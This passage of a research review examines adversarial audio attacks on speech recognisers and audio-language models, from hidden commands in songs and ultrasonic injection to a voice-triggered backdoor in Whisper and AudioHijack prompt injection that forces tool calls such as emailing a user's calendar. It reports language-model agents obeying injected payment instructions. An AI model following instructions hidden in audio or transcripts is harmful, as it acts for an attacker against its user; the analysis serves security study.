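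These percentages are shares of words, not of complete commands. The second command told the phone to call a nine-digit number, and one wrong digit would be enough to call the wrong number. The command was 12 words long, so if Kaldi got 96% of the words right, the share of attempts with no mistakes could be anywhere from 52% to 96%, depending on whether the errors were spread out or concentrated in a few attempts. If it got 60% of the words right, that share could be as low as zero.

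The perturbations also had to be much stronger over the air. The signal-to-noise ratio fell below 2 dB, so the perturbation had about 70% as much energy as the song. In Yuan and colleagues' survey of 204 people, between 15% and 28% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the files meant for direct input, depending on the type of music, but 65% did in the over-the-air versions. These results suggest that the paper understates the difference when it calls the over-the-air perturbations "slightly bigger". Many listeners blamed a loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and only about 2% thought that the noise came from the song. Nobody identified a word of any command, even after repeated listening.

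The song covers the command, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that parts of the song also combine with the perturbation to form the command's speech sounds. When they started from silence instead of a song, the result worked but sounded much like the spoken command. When they played only the difference between an altered song and the original, Kaldi did not recognise it. The more noise the command had to withstand, the less the recognisers' input resembled the song and the more it resembled the command. The researchers also tried the songs on other recognisers, with mixed results.

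### Commands below the threshold of hearing

Schönherr and colleagues attacked a different Kaldi recogniser, trained on more than 80 hours of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. They fed sound files directly to the recogniser and used masking to hide the perturbations. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an altered recording of a newspaper sentence about a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you."

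Hiding the added noise made the attack less reliable. Without hiding, the word error rate against the target text was 1.4%, but the noise exceeded the hearing thresholds by 11.6 dB on average. Limiting the noise to at most 20 dB above the thresholds reduced this average to 7.0 dB but raised the error rate to 64%. Fitting the target text to the timing of the original recording lowered the figures to 5.5 dB and 36%. Both steps used a fixed 500 rounds of computation.

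The study's headline success rate of 98% comes from a different test, in which the search continued until Kaldi returned exactly the target text, for up to 5,000 rounds. It succeeded for 98 of 100 speech recordings when the perturbation could exceed the thresholds by 40 dB, and for 91 of 100 pieces of music when it could not exceed them. The researchers report that 500 rounds on a ten-second file take less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so the hardest examples, which need up to 5,000, would take about ten times as long. This is still far quicker than the 32 hours for Sphinx, although the Sphinx attack also had to work through a loudspeaker.

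These perturbations were weaker than those in CommanderSong. Schönherr and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.8 dB at an allowance of 20 dB, against 15.3 dB for CommanderSong. Relative to the original sound, their perturbations had less than a quarter of the energy of CommanderSong's. The two attacks used different Kaldi models and recordings, so masking may not account for all of the improvement.

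Twenty-two listeners transcribed original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproofed room. Their word error rate was 12.6% for both, so the perturbation did not make the original speech harder to understand. They transcribed none of the hidden text except common short words that also occurred in the original. Even when they heard the perturbation alone, nobody recognised any speech in it.

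Listeners could sometimes hear the perturbations. In a second test, they compared each original with several altered versions and rated their quality. They clearly preferred the versions with masking to those without, but usually rated the original highest. One altered recording of birdsong was rated close to its original. Someone who hears only the altered version would be less likely to notice the difference. The researchers recommend hiding commands in music or birdsong because recordings that already contain speech require larger changes.

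All these sounds reached Kaldi as audio files. *Imperio* (2019) extended the attack on hybrid recognisers to real rooms by computing each perturbation to work in many simulated rooms with different echoes. The attack worked over distances of metres, and without a line of sight, when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Perturbations based on simulated rooms were more robust than those based on measurements of real ones, so an attacker doesn't need to visit the room beforehand but still needs to know the recogniser.

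### What changed with the neural network

The attack on Sphinx produced white noise, while the attacks on Kaldi produced songs and intelligible speech. Kaldi's neural network helps explain the difference, because an attacker can use its gradients to change any recording a little at a time, keeping the parts that already suit the command.

Carlini and colleagues had already used gradient descent against Sphinx, which did not use a neural network, but only to find a sound that matched features they had chosen beforehand. They built that sound from scratch, and noise was good enough because they wanted a command that nobody could understand.

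The recogniser and the attack method thus changed together. None of these experiments tried to hide a command for Sphinx in a song, so they do not show whether Gaussian mixtures would have made this harder. Such an attack may well have needed a stronger perturbation, since a song's features can lie far from the Gaussians of the required states. Testing this would mean attacking both kinds of recogniser with the same song, command and noise limit.

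### What the dictionary and language model prevented

Every path through Sphinx's hidden Markov model produces a sequence of words from its dictionary, so no sound can make it output a name that the dictionary lacks. This gives little protection against ordinary commands, which consist of common words. The Kaldi recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked had a dictionary of more than 100,000 entries.

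Carlini and colleagues attacked Sphinx without a language model. They left out the grammar, the list of permitted word sequences, and let any word follow any other with equal probability. They note that this made the attack harder. In early attempts, Sphinx often returned near misses, such as "browse two evil dot com" instead of "browse to evil dot com". A grammar that allowed only valid commands would have excluded most of these errors and made Sphinx more likely to recognise an approximate sound as the intended command. The same grammar would block any command it did not list, so it protects a device only if it omits the dangerous commands.

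The attacks succeeded even though Kaldi's search used a grammar as well as a dictionary. They worked even with the sentence about the space invader, which is not typical of the *Wall Street Journal*. Yuan and colleagues needed longer to hide "GPS" and "airplane" than other words, probably because these were rare in the recogniser's training data. The attackers may have needed stronger perturbations because of the language model, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the network.

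Timing constrained the attacks more clearly. Sphinx models each speech sound as three states that must occur in order, so each sound takes at least three frames. Schönherr and colleagues found that their attack on Kaldi worked best at four speech sounds per second or fewer and became much less accurate at higher rates. At four sounds per second, "Okay Google, take a picture", which has about 17 speech sounds, needs a recording of just over four seconds. The obfuscated version for Sphinx lasted one second, but it did not have to fit into an existing recording.

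### Where these recognisers ran

Both toolkits had practical uses when researchers attacked them. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues listed Jasper, an open-source voice assistant, and the Gnome desktop's voice commands among the software that used Sphinx. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi. Yuan and colleagues knew of no commercial device based on Kaldi that year, so they combined an iPhone's microphone with Kaldi on a computer.

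Even if the Echo did use Kaldi, the attacks might not have worked on it, because they required the parameters of the trained network. Amazon did not publish these, and Schönherr and colleagues did not try to extract them. The products may also have changed completely since then.

The success rates were measured on particular models trained before 2020, so they are best treated as historical. An attacker would have to compute new perturbations for a retrained recogniser, which might be easier or harder. But an old installation that nobody has updated still has the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses.

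## Laboratory attacks on end-to-end recognisers and keyword spotters

In 2018, the same year as *CommanderSong*, Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source CTC network. They took 100 recordings from a public test set and picked ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each. In all 1,000 attacks, DeepSpeech's output matched the target letter for letter.

They measured each perturbation by its largest sample rather than by its energy, which the signal-to-noise ratio uses. By this measure, the perturbations were on average 31 dB below the recordings, or about a thirty-fifth of the amplitude, and 95% were 15 to 45 dB below. Each took about an hour to compute on one graphics processor.

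Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was much easier than making it transcribe chosen words. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech was enough to suppress the transcription. For DeepSpeech to transcribe five seconds of classical music as a sentence, the perturbation had to be only 20 dB below the music, about 18 times as strong in amplitude relative to the original. Each extra letter in the target text added roughly 0.1 dB to the perturbation needed.

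The perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and adding faint random noise to the file could also ruin them. Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations that withstood such noise but were about 10 dB louder. Other researchers have since attacked open recognisers over the air, as Protopopov did in 2026 against wav2vec, with full access to the network's parameters.

### Encoder-decoders and Whisper

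In 2019 Qin and colleagues made an encoder-decoder recogniser transcribe full sentences of their choosing, with a success rate of 100%. They used auditory masking to hide the perturbations they added to the audio. They tested the versions designed to withstand echo only in simulated rooms.

Whisper was a harder test because OpenAI had trained it on far more varied speech. The English-only versions learned from 438,000 hours of recordings, and the multilingual versions from those and another 243,000 hours. Whisper copes well with ordinary background noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) asked whether it copes equally well with noise computed to cause errors. They knew all of Whisper's parameters and gave it the altered recordings as files.

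Olivier and Raj perturbed 75 audiobook recordings to try to make Whisper transcribe them incorrectly. In a second attack, they tried to make it transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". For comparison, they also attacked a smaller encoder-decoder from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on audiobooks.

| Model | WER, untouched speech | WER, white noise as strong as the speech | WER, perturbation at 40 dB SNR | Command forced |
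|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 of 17 |
| Whisper tiny, English | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 16 of 17 |
| Whisper base, English | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 17 of 17 |
| Whisper small, English | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 14 of 17 |
| Whisper medium, English | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 13 of 17 |
| Whisper tiny, multilingual | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 |
| Whisper base, multilingual | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 |
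| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 |
| Whisper medium, multilingual | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 |

A perturbation at 40 dB, which has a ten-thousandth of the energy of the speech, caused about as many errors in the largest Whisper model as white noise with the same energy as the speech. The small Whisper models made far fewer errors than SpeechBrain in white noise, but at best slightly fewer under attack. Training on huge amounts of varied speech evidently protected Whisper against random noise but did little against noise computed for an attack.

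Larger Whisper models made fewer errors under attack, and multilingual models were harder to force into transcribing a chosen sentence than English-only ones. The attack succeeded in 60 of 68 attempts on the four English-only models and in 47 of 68 on the multilingual models of the same sizes. This is suggestive at best, since Olivier and Raj used the same 17 recordings and the same sentence throughout. The lowest result, 9 out of 17, is compatible with a true rate between 28% and 77%, and the largest model's result, 14 out of 17, is compatible with a true rate between 57% and 96%.

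Forcing the sentence on the larger multilingual models also took stronger perturbations. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 26.6 dB for the largest, compared with around 40 dB for the English-only models. Olivier and Raj say that they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, but they can't have applied that rule to every attack in the table, so the success rate for the largest model may be too high by their own standard.

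Whisper's first output token was unusually hard to change, and the standard attack often failed until Olivier and Raj doubled that token's weight in the calculation. An attacker can easily make the same adjustment. Computing a perturbation for the medium model took about 25 minutes, so this method is no use against live speech.

### One sound for every sentence

An attacker who doesn't know what the user will say needs a universal perturbation, a single added sound meant to work whatever the speech. Lu and colleagues tested four-second universal perturbations on more than 5,500 audiobook sentences.

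With the sound mixed into the speech, the transducer output "thank you" in only 2% to 3% of cases and an empty transcript in 15% to 19%. With the sound placed before the speech, it output "thank you" in 36% to 38% of cases and an empty transcript in 41% to 47%. The ranges cover two test sets, one with clearer speech.

Lu and colleagues did not try to hide these universal sounds, whose peaks were about as high as those of the speech. When they capped the sound at an eighth of the largest value the file format allows, the transducer produced an empty transcript in about 30% of cases. At a sixteenth, it did so in fewer than 4%, so it resisted quiet universal sounds fairly well.

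A sound with peaks 23 dB below the speech made their encoder-decoder output "thank you" more than 99% of the time. Longer phrases worked less often. "To be or not to be" succeeded in about 70% of cases, and adding "that is the question" reduced this to 2%. The CTC network almost never output "thank you".

When the sound only had to cause errors, the CTC network did worst, although it had best resisted a forced phrase. Its word error rate on the clearer test set was 106%, compared with 88% for the transducer and 76% for the encoder-decoder. Some of these errors may have occurred because the sound was loud enough to drown out speech, whatever its computed pattern, but the CTC network can hardly be called robust if it doesn't recognise users' commands.

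### Keyword spotters

A keyword spotter is much easier to force into a chosen result because its vocabulary is small. An attacker who wants a particular sentence from DeepSpeech has to control the output in every one of 50 frames a second, but against a keyword spotter she only has to raise the score of one label above the others. If there are ten labels, even random errors will give the label she wants about one time in nine, whereas in a free transcript they will practically never spell out a chosen sentence.

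A keyword spotter's output also contains fewer signs of an attack than a transcript does. In a transcript, a few words left over from the user's own sentence may make the command ungrammatical, and a language model or the language-understanding stage may then reject it. A keyword spotter's false label, such as "left" in place of "right", is itself a valid output and has no neighbouring words that could expose the error. The device's rule for combining results from successive stretches of sound can still help, since it may require the false label to persist.

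In *Did You Hear That?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava attacked a network that recognised single spoken commands. Their genetic algorithm used the network's output scores but none of its parameters. It changed only the least significant bits of some of the audio samples and obtained the label they wanted in 87% of cases. In 89% of cases the noise did not change what listeners heard.

A similar search was much less successful with whole phrases. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, combined a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients to attack a speech-to-text network. After 3,000 rounds, 35% of the transcripts matched their targets exactly. The transcripts averaged 89% similarity to their targets, so many of the failures must have been near misses. One would expect whole phrases to be harder, though the two experiments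 differ in more than vocabulary.

Attacks on keyword spotters can also require less precise timing. AdvPulse, an attack from 2020, used a single sound, disguised as background noise and lasting less than a second, to force a chosen label whatever the user said. Li, Zeng and colleagues report in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* that AdvPulse worked through the air from up to 2.7 metres and exploited convolutional networks' insensitivity to timing. Such a network can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in the recording, so the attacker didn't have to synchronise the sound with the user's voice.

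SpecPatch, from 2022, attacked DeepSpeech, which produces free text, with half-second pulses. It worked from one metre, but Li and colleagues report that it fails when the user speaks four words or more, because the recogniser transcribes the remaining words too.

The language classifier in multilingual Whisper models is open to the same kind of attack. Before transcribing, Whisper picks one of a fixed set of languages, and Olivier and Raj computed perturbations to make it pick the wrong one. This can spoil the transcript but doesn't let the attacker choose the words. At an SNR of 45 dB and with only 30 iterations, they raised the medium model's word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. English and Italian, for which Whisper had much more training data, were less affected. A universal perturbation that made Whisper classify speech as Serbian raised the error rate by 20 to 40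 percentage points in every other language they tested.

### VRIFLE: changing a command while the user speaks

Li and colleagues designed VRIFLE, presented in 2024, to attack while the owner is giving a command, because an owner may notice a silent phone waking up and answering. During a command, the device's light and spoken reply seem normal. The attacker sends a perturbation by ultrasound, and the microphone demodulates it and records it together with the owner's voice. The target was DeepSpeech2, a later CTC network than the one Carlini and Wagner attacked. The attacker knows the network's parameters and has a phone of the same model as the victim's, but doesn't know what the owner will say.

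An ordinary ultrasonic command doesn't work while someone else is speaking. Li and colleagues sent ten commands to four phones 50 cm away and had Microsoft's speech service transcribe the recordings. Without competing speech, the service got 11% of the characters wrong on average. When someone else's speech played at the same time, up to 96% of the characters differed from the attacker's command, although the ultrasound was at least 20 dB louder than the speech. The attacker therefore needs a sound that overrides the speech, as a universal perturbation does.

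Perturbations that worked as files failed after the trip through the microphone. To allow for the changes on the way, Li and colleagues estimated the recording as

recording ≈ x + h ∗ δ + n.

Here x is the owner's speech and δ is the perturbation. The filter h describes how strongly each frequency of δ arrives after modulation, travel through the air and demodulation, and ∗ means applying the filter to δ. The noise that the ultrasonic carrier itself causes in the microphone is n.

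This is only an approximation, because a linear filter cannot fully represent nonlinear demodulation. Moving the phone by 3 cm also visibly changed the recording. Li and colleagues therefore measured both h and n from 25 angles, which took about eight minutes, and searched for a perturbation that worked on average over these measurements. They also varied the owner's words and volume, the echoes in the room and the starting time (by up to a tenth of a second). In use, a microphone detected the owner's voice and triggered the ultrasound, with an average delay of 27 milliseconds from 4 metres away.

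VRIFLE uses a 1.2-second perturbation to produce the command, such as "open the door", then a five-second one, repeated if necessary, to mute whatever else the owner says. Muting removes the leftover words that limited SpecPatch and stops the owner from correcting the command.

Because nobody can hear the ultrasound, Li and colleagues could make both sounds as strong as they liked. In a simulation with 29,150 recorded commands, capping the perturbation at a fifth of full scale left 649 commands changed to "open the door" and 1,591 muted. Without the cap, those numbers rose to 18,946 (65%) and 27,531 (94%). Muting a command was easier than changing it to a chosen sentence, as with the first DeepSpeech. In another simulation, with ten different target commands and 7,200 recordings, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time for every target. Li and colleagues don't explain why these rates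 are so much higher than 65%.

For the physical tests, they played recorded speech through a loudspeaker, directed the ultrasound at a phone and passed the phone's recording to DeepSpeech2. Four kinds of ultrasonic signal, each with 120 recordings, show how much the microphone model contributed:

| Ultrasonic signal | Recordings transcribed as the attacker's command |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spoken command | 0% |
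| Perturbation computed without a model of the microphone | 0% |
| Perturbation computed with a simple low-pass filter as the model | 22% |
| Perturbation computed with the full model | 100% |

The full version worked every time from up to 9 metres, in 89% of attempts at 10 metres, and less often beyond that. It had to be about as loud as the owner's voice in the recording to work more than half the time, and 5 dB louder to work in 95% of attempts, which would be impossible to miss in an audible attack.

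A portable emitter with eight small transducers worked reliably up to 1.5 metres away. A high-end household loudspeaker had a range of only about 20 cm, but with it an attacker could hide the perturbation in a video that the victim plays.

VRIFLE depends on the microphone as well as the recogniser. Perturbations fitted to each of five recording devices worked in 97% of attempts on average. The one fitted to a Xiaomi Mix 2S worked 94% of the time on a Pixel 3a XL, but only 32% on an iPhone 14 Pro. The attacker also needs the recogniser's parameters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is much less universal without them.

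These tests used the phones only as microphones. The phones' own assistants never processed the recordings, so the results don't show that VRIFLE would work against Siri or Google Assistant.

VRIFLE's results on DeepSpeech2, a CTC network, also cast doubt on whether CTC itself protects against universal phrases. Lu and colleagues could force almost no phrases on the CTC network they tested. One likely reason for the difference is that their sound lasted four seconds and left the rest of a long sentence untouched, while VRIFLE's muting sound continues for as long as the owner speaks. DeepSpeech2's older kind of encoder and the short test commands may also explain some of the difference.

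### Recognisers compromised before deployment

All these attacks change the sound and leave the recogniser unaltered. An attacker who can retrain the model before its users receive it can instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger and work normally otherwise. The trigger is usually an added sound. In *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta trained Whisper to output false transcripts when the audio contained particular environmental noises. Other researchers have used ultrasonic triggers.

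*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) presented a backdoor that needs no added sound. The voice of one chosen person activates it when they speak. The attacker does not need to be near the microphone, but must have had access to the model during fine-tuning, as a dishonest supplier or employee might.

Whisper's encoder retains information about the speaker, although a recogniser should give the same text for the same words whoever says them. Krčo and colleagues made the speaker information more prominent by training the model to identify 251 audiobook readers while transcribing them. They then trained it on recordings of a target person with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. For their main target, the actress Judi Dench, two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program were enough for the attack.

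The backdoor worked in two different architectures. Whisper's medium model, an encoder-decoder, output the false transcript "I am hacked" for 90% of new recordings of Dench and about 2% of recordings of other speakers. A CTC version of Parakeet, an open recogniser from Nvidia, output it for 97% of Dench's recordings and none of the other speakers'. Success varied more with the target speaker than between these two models. With four other actors as targets, the average success rate on Whisper ranged from 50% to 68%.

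Some people whose voices resembled the target's also triggered the backdoor. When Naomi Watts was the target, Whisper output the false transcript for 11% of recordings of the speakers whose voices were most like hers. The backdoor also raised word error rates, which a careful buyer might notice. On FLEURS, a set of recordings that Krčo and colleagues had not used in training, Whisper's rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, while Parakeet's rose by only about one percentage point.

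A more subtle version reversed the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing "not". It succeeded in only 35% of the recordings where this was possible, and it raised Whisper's error rate on FLEURS to almost 20%. To change what someone says, the model must combine the voice with the words, which was harder for it to learn than a fixed phrase.

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to append an instruction to transfer $5,000. The instruction appeared in 93% of transcripts of Dench's speech in their detailed results, though their summary gives 97%. When given transcripts containing it, four language-model agents with access to a simulated bank made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Overall, roughly 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer.

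The transcript shows the added instruction but not that the target's voice caused it. Testers who don't know the target could try thousands of other voices without finding the backdoor. But when Krčo and colleagues trained two Whisper models further on clean speech, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.3% or less, even when that speech did not include the target's voice. The main danger is to users who deploy such a recogniser exactly as they received it.

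## Laboratory attacks on audio-language models

By autumn 2026, several consumer assistants ran on large language models. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on its smart speakers and displays in October 2025, and by the following spring Gemini had reached 16 countries, according to The Gadgeteer (2026). Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025. It combines Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's own Nova and other language models, according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*. In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of Siri with models built in collaboration with Google (Apple, 2026). Apple released that year's major software updates on 14 September, but Siri AI was not initially available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

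### Text or audio as input

Speech can reach a language model in two ways. In a transcribe-first assistant, a recogniser transcribes the request and passes only the text to the language model. In a direct-audio assistant, an audio-language model receives the sound itself, encoded as vectors or tokens.

The makers' descriptions don't show which design their assistants use. Amazon contrasts Nova Sonic, its model that handles speech and text together, with the traditional chain of separate models. When Nova Sonic launched in April 2025, VentureBeat reported that Alexa+ already used Nova Sonic's speech encoder and synthesiser. This doesn't establish whether Alexa+ turns speech into text first, because an encoder's vectors can go either straight into a language model or to a stage that converts them to text. Amazon may also have changed the design since.

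Apple describes its larger on-device model as natively multimodal and credits it with more accurate dictation. On devices that can run it, a language model therefore does the transcribing, but it is unclear whether Siri requests reach the other models as text or as sound. Google mainly describes what Gemini for Home can do around the house, and its design is no clearer. Laboratory results on audio-language models therefore may not apply to these three assistants.

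### From a wrong transcript to a wrong action

In an older assistant, a wrong transcript does harm only if the language-understanding stage matches it to an action the maker has defined. An audio-language model with tools instead writes the action itself, naming a tool such as "send email" and supplying the address and message, and the surrounding software carries it out. If a perturbation controls that output, the attacker chooses the action, and there may be no transcript in which anyone could notice the mistake.

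Newer assistants can also do more. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) mentions that Alexa+ can order takeaway and book flights. The sample requests in MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* include finding a door code that a friend texted and sending someone all of the day's photos. Two such actions in a row can find private information and send it to a stranger, and a user can't take back a sent email the way she can correct a dictation error.

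### How AudioHijack works

Chen, Wang and colleagues report the most extensive results on such attacks, using a method they call AudioHijack. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model processes for someone else. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the one trying to get a forbidden answer out of the model.

In AudioHijack, the attacker is a third party who controls only a recording. A user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting, identify a song or explain what happens in an online video. The attacker may have taken part in the meeting, posted the video or sent a clip to a software agent that opens attachments on its own. She cannot see or change the user's typed or spoken request, but she knows the model's architecture and parameters. According to Chen and colleagues, only one earlier study had tried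 this kind of attack, and it tested two models using audible perturbations.

The attacker doesn't know the request in advance, so the computation averages over many sample requests and pushes the model's attention towards the recording. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of both steps on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral. Recordings fitted to one typed and one spoken request produced the intended behaviour with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings fitted to many requests succeeded with more than 77%, and the attention step raised that rate by a further 1 to 14 percentage points. With just 20 sample requests, the success rate was at least 64%.

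To hide the change, Chen and colleagues filtered each short stretch of the recording with a brief pattern, initially the echo of a real room. They then adjusted these patterns until the model gave the response they wanted. Echo follows the sound that causes it, so most of the added energy falls where the recording already has energy. Chen and colleagues consider music, which often contains reverberation anyway, the best cover.

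The signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 29 dB for speech and 30 dB for music, compared with 22 and 27 dB when Chen and colleagues added an ordinary perturbation and penalised its size. But they compared the altered recordings with versions that already had a natural echo, so the ratios leave out the echo itself, which may be the most noticeable change. They call the result imperceptible based on automatic measures of sound quality, without having tested it on listeners.

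### Thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Nine take in audio as continuous vectors, three as discrete tokens, and Kimi-Audio as both. The first experiment used ten target responses. In some, the model claims that it cannot hear the audio or cannot help. In others, it states a falsehood, such as that ice cream improves memory, passes on a link to a fraudulent website, or announces that it will now talk like a pirate.

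For each model and target, the researchers fitted a 15-second recording to 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others, for a total of 13,000 trials. The exact target words appeared in 89% to 95% of responses on average, depending on the kind of behaviour. Three language models used as judges found the intended behaviour in 84% to 94%. The judges' figures are lower partly because two of the tested models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the intended falsehood and then corrected it.

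These trials used only 130 altered recordings, one for each combination of model and target. They are good evidence that a successful recording keeps working when the request changes, but weaker evidence of how often the method would succeed with a different song or voice.

The attacks succeeded much less often against SpeechGPT, the model with only 1,000 audio tokens. The target words appeared in 23% to 57% of its responses, and the judges found the behaviour in 15% to 42%. Both averages were above 90% for the other models, including the other two token-based ones, so turning sound into tokens evidently doesn't protect a model by itself.

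Three of the models could also call tools, and Chen and colleagues gave them ones for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. In some attacks the perturbation made the model output the complete tool call. In others it made the model output only a sentence announcing the action, and the model then had to write the call itself. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool with the right details.

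| Action the attacker wanted | Forced output | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Complete call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| | Announcement | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Complete call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| | Announcement | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar and email it | Announcement | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Forcing the complete call worked better in five of the six possible comparisons. Still, the models usually completed an action they had only announced, so an attacker doesn't have to control every word. The attacker can't control every word in the last task, because the email has to contain whatever the calendar returns.

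Voxtral-Mini's figure was 59% because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stalled the attack. This was the most harmful of the tasks, and asking for confirmation stopped more attempts than any difference in how the three models take in audio.

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as average success rates of 79% to 96%. Both ends of that range come from the tool tests, where the average across the three models was 96% for the web search with a complete call and 79% for emailing the calendar. Success rates on individual models were both higher and lower than these averages.

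### Longer recordings and less predictable answers

Because meetings and podcasts last much longer than 15 seconds, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds within longer recordings of company earnings calls. They tried to make Gemma-3n, Google's small open model, respond that it could not hear the audio. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials with a one-minute recording but in 58% with a ten-minute one, presumably because the model's attention was spread over more unaltered audio. When they altered 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording, success rose to 89%. They could not test longer recordings because their hardware ran out of memory. Gemma-3n was also the smallest model tested, and this response was one of the simplest targets, so triggering a tool call with audio hidden in an hour-long podcast may well be harder.

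Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and developers can adjust the amount of randomness. Increasing it weakened the attack on Voxtral-Mini, especially attempts to trigger tool calls, because one wrong character can make a call unusable. Even at nearly twice the default setting, the attack's success rate stayed above 60%. More randomness would also break some of the tool calls that users want.

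### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial services. Two of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, are closely related to open models, so the researchers could compute the attacks on their own copies of those open models. For the third, the larger Voxtral Small, they reused the recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

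| Intended behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a fraudulent link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Makes an unauthorised tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

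The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models, 50 for each behaviour, so an untested recording would do worse. With samples this small, a difference of about ten percentage points may be due to chance, but the gap between the two Mistral services is larger than that for every behaviour. The relative gap is widest for fraudulent links, where Voxtral Small's figure is about a quarter of Voxtral Mini's. That behaviour requires the model to produce an exact web address, whereas a refusal to help can be worded in many ways.

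The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows transfer only between closely related models, although they conclude that the attack transfers even between different architectures. For two of the three services, the attacker had access to practically the same model, and the third service's model came from the same maker and used the same encoder. They concede elsewhere that transfer between models is still insufficient, especially between families. An attacker who knows only Voxtral's parameters therefore has no demonstrated way to attack Gemini or Claude, but would be better placed against a company that sells access to a model whose parameters are also public.

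The services were also simpler than a finished assistant, because the researchers supplied the tools themselves and called the models through the interface that developers use. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the study tested direct interactions with the model and that developers could add further protection in their applications. This is a fair limitation, although it leaves the protection to developers. One simple measure, adding a warning about injected instructions to the model's prompt, did little to stop most of the attacks on Voxtral-Mini.

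### What the press reports added

Futurism's account opens by describing how "inaudible sounds" in a video playing in the background take over a smart speaker or a phone's assistant. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also lists smart speakers among the systems that the researchers had shown could be hijacked.

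AudioHijack does not use ultrasound, though the word "inaudible" may suggest it. Its changes are echoes of an audible recording and lie within the range of human hearing. If people don't notice them, it is because they sound natural. A microphone that rejected all ultrasound would still record them. Sending commands to a speech-driven language model by near-ultrasound is a separate attack that relies on different physics.

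Chen and colleagues gave every altered recording to the models as a file and did not test smart speakers or other household devices. A recording played in a living room would pick up the room's own echo on top of the computed one, and many earlier perturbations failed once room echo was added. The attack might still work, since other researchers have computed perturbations that withstand echo, but AudioHijack's success rates don't measure this. For now, the realistic danger is a file that a user uploads or an agent fetches on its own, because it reaches the model without passing through a loudspeaker or microphone.

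### Transcribe-first and direct-audio assistants

AudioHijack doesn't show whether direct-audio assistants are easier to attack than transcribe-first ones, because all 13 models tested take in audio directly. A fair test would use the same language model in both designs, with the same tools, recordings and limit on the perturbation.

Evidence from recognisers suggests that converting speech to a transcript does not reliably stop malicious commands from reaching a language model. In the backdoor experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the attackers tampered with the recogniser, and language-model agents often carried out a false payment instruction that reached them in its transcript. Olivier and Raj forced a command into Whisper's transcripts by changing only the sound. Because these experiments were separate, multiplying their success rates would not give a sensible estimate of how often an attack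 on a complete assistant would succeed.

Transcribing the audio before it reaches the language model makes one part of the attack harder. A perturbation can determine what the recogniser writes, but the language model may treat those words as part of the recording instead of as an instruction. When the model takes audio directly, the perturbation can act on the model's own output, so the model has less opportunity to disregard the instruction. Developers can also check a transcript before any tool runs.

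The transcribe-first design may suit the attacker better in another respect. She needs only the recogniser's parameters, which she can download if the developer has used an open model such as Whisper. The same false transcript would then reach the language model, even if the developer regularly replaces that model. The weaker results on Voxtral Small suggest that AudioHijack depended more on the language model.

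Against commands sent by ultrasound or laser, a transcript offers little protection, because the recording really does contain the attacker's words.

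## Comparisons of the same attack across architectures

Researchers can compare recognisers under one attack in two ways. They can give the same finished sound to several recognisers, which shows whether the sound transfers between them, or they can repeat the attack's computation separately for each recogniser, which shows how well each one withstands an attacker who knows its parameters. A recogniser may do well in one test and badly in the other.

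### Attacks on shared signal processing

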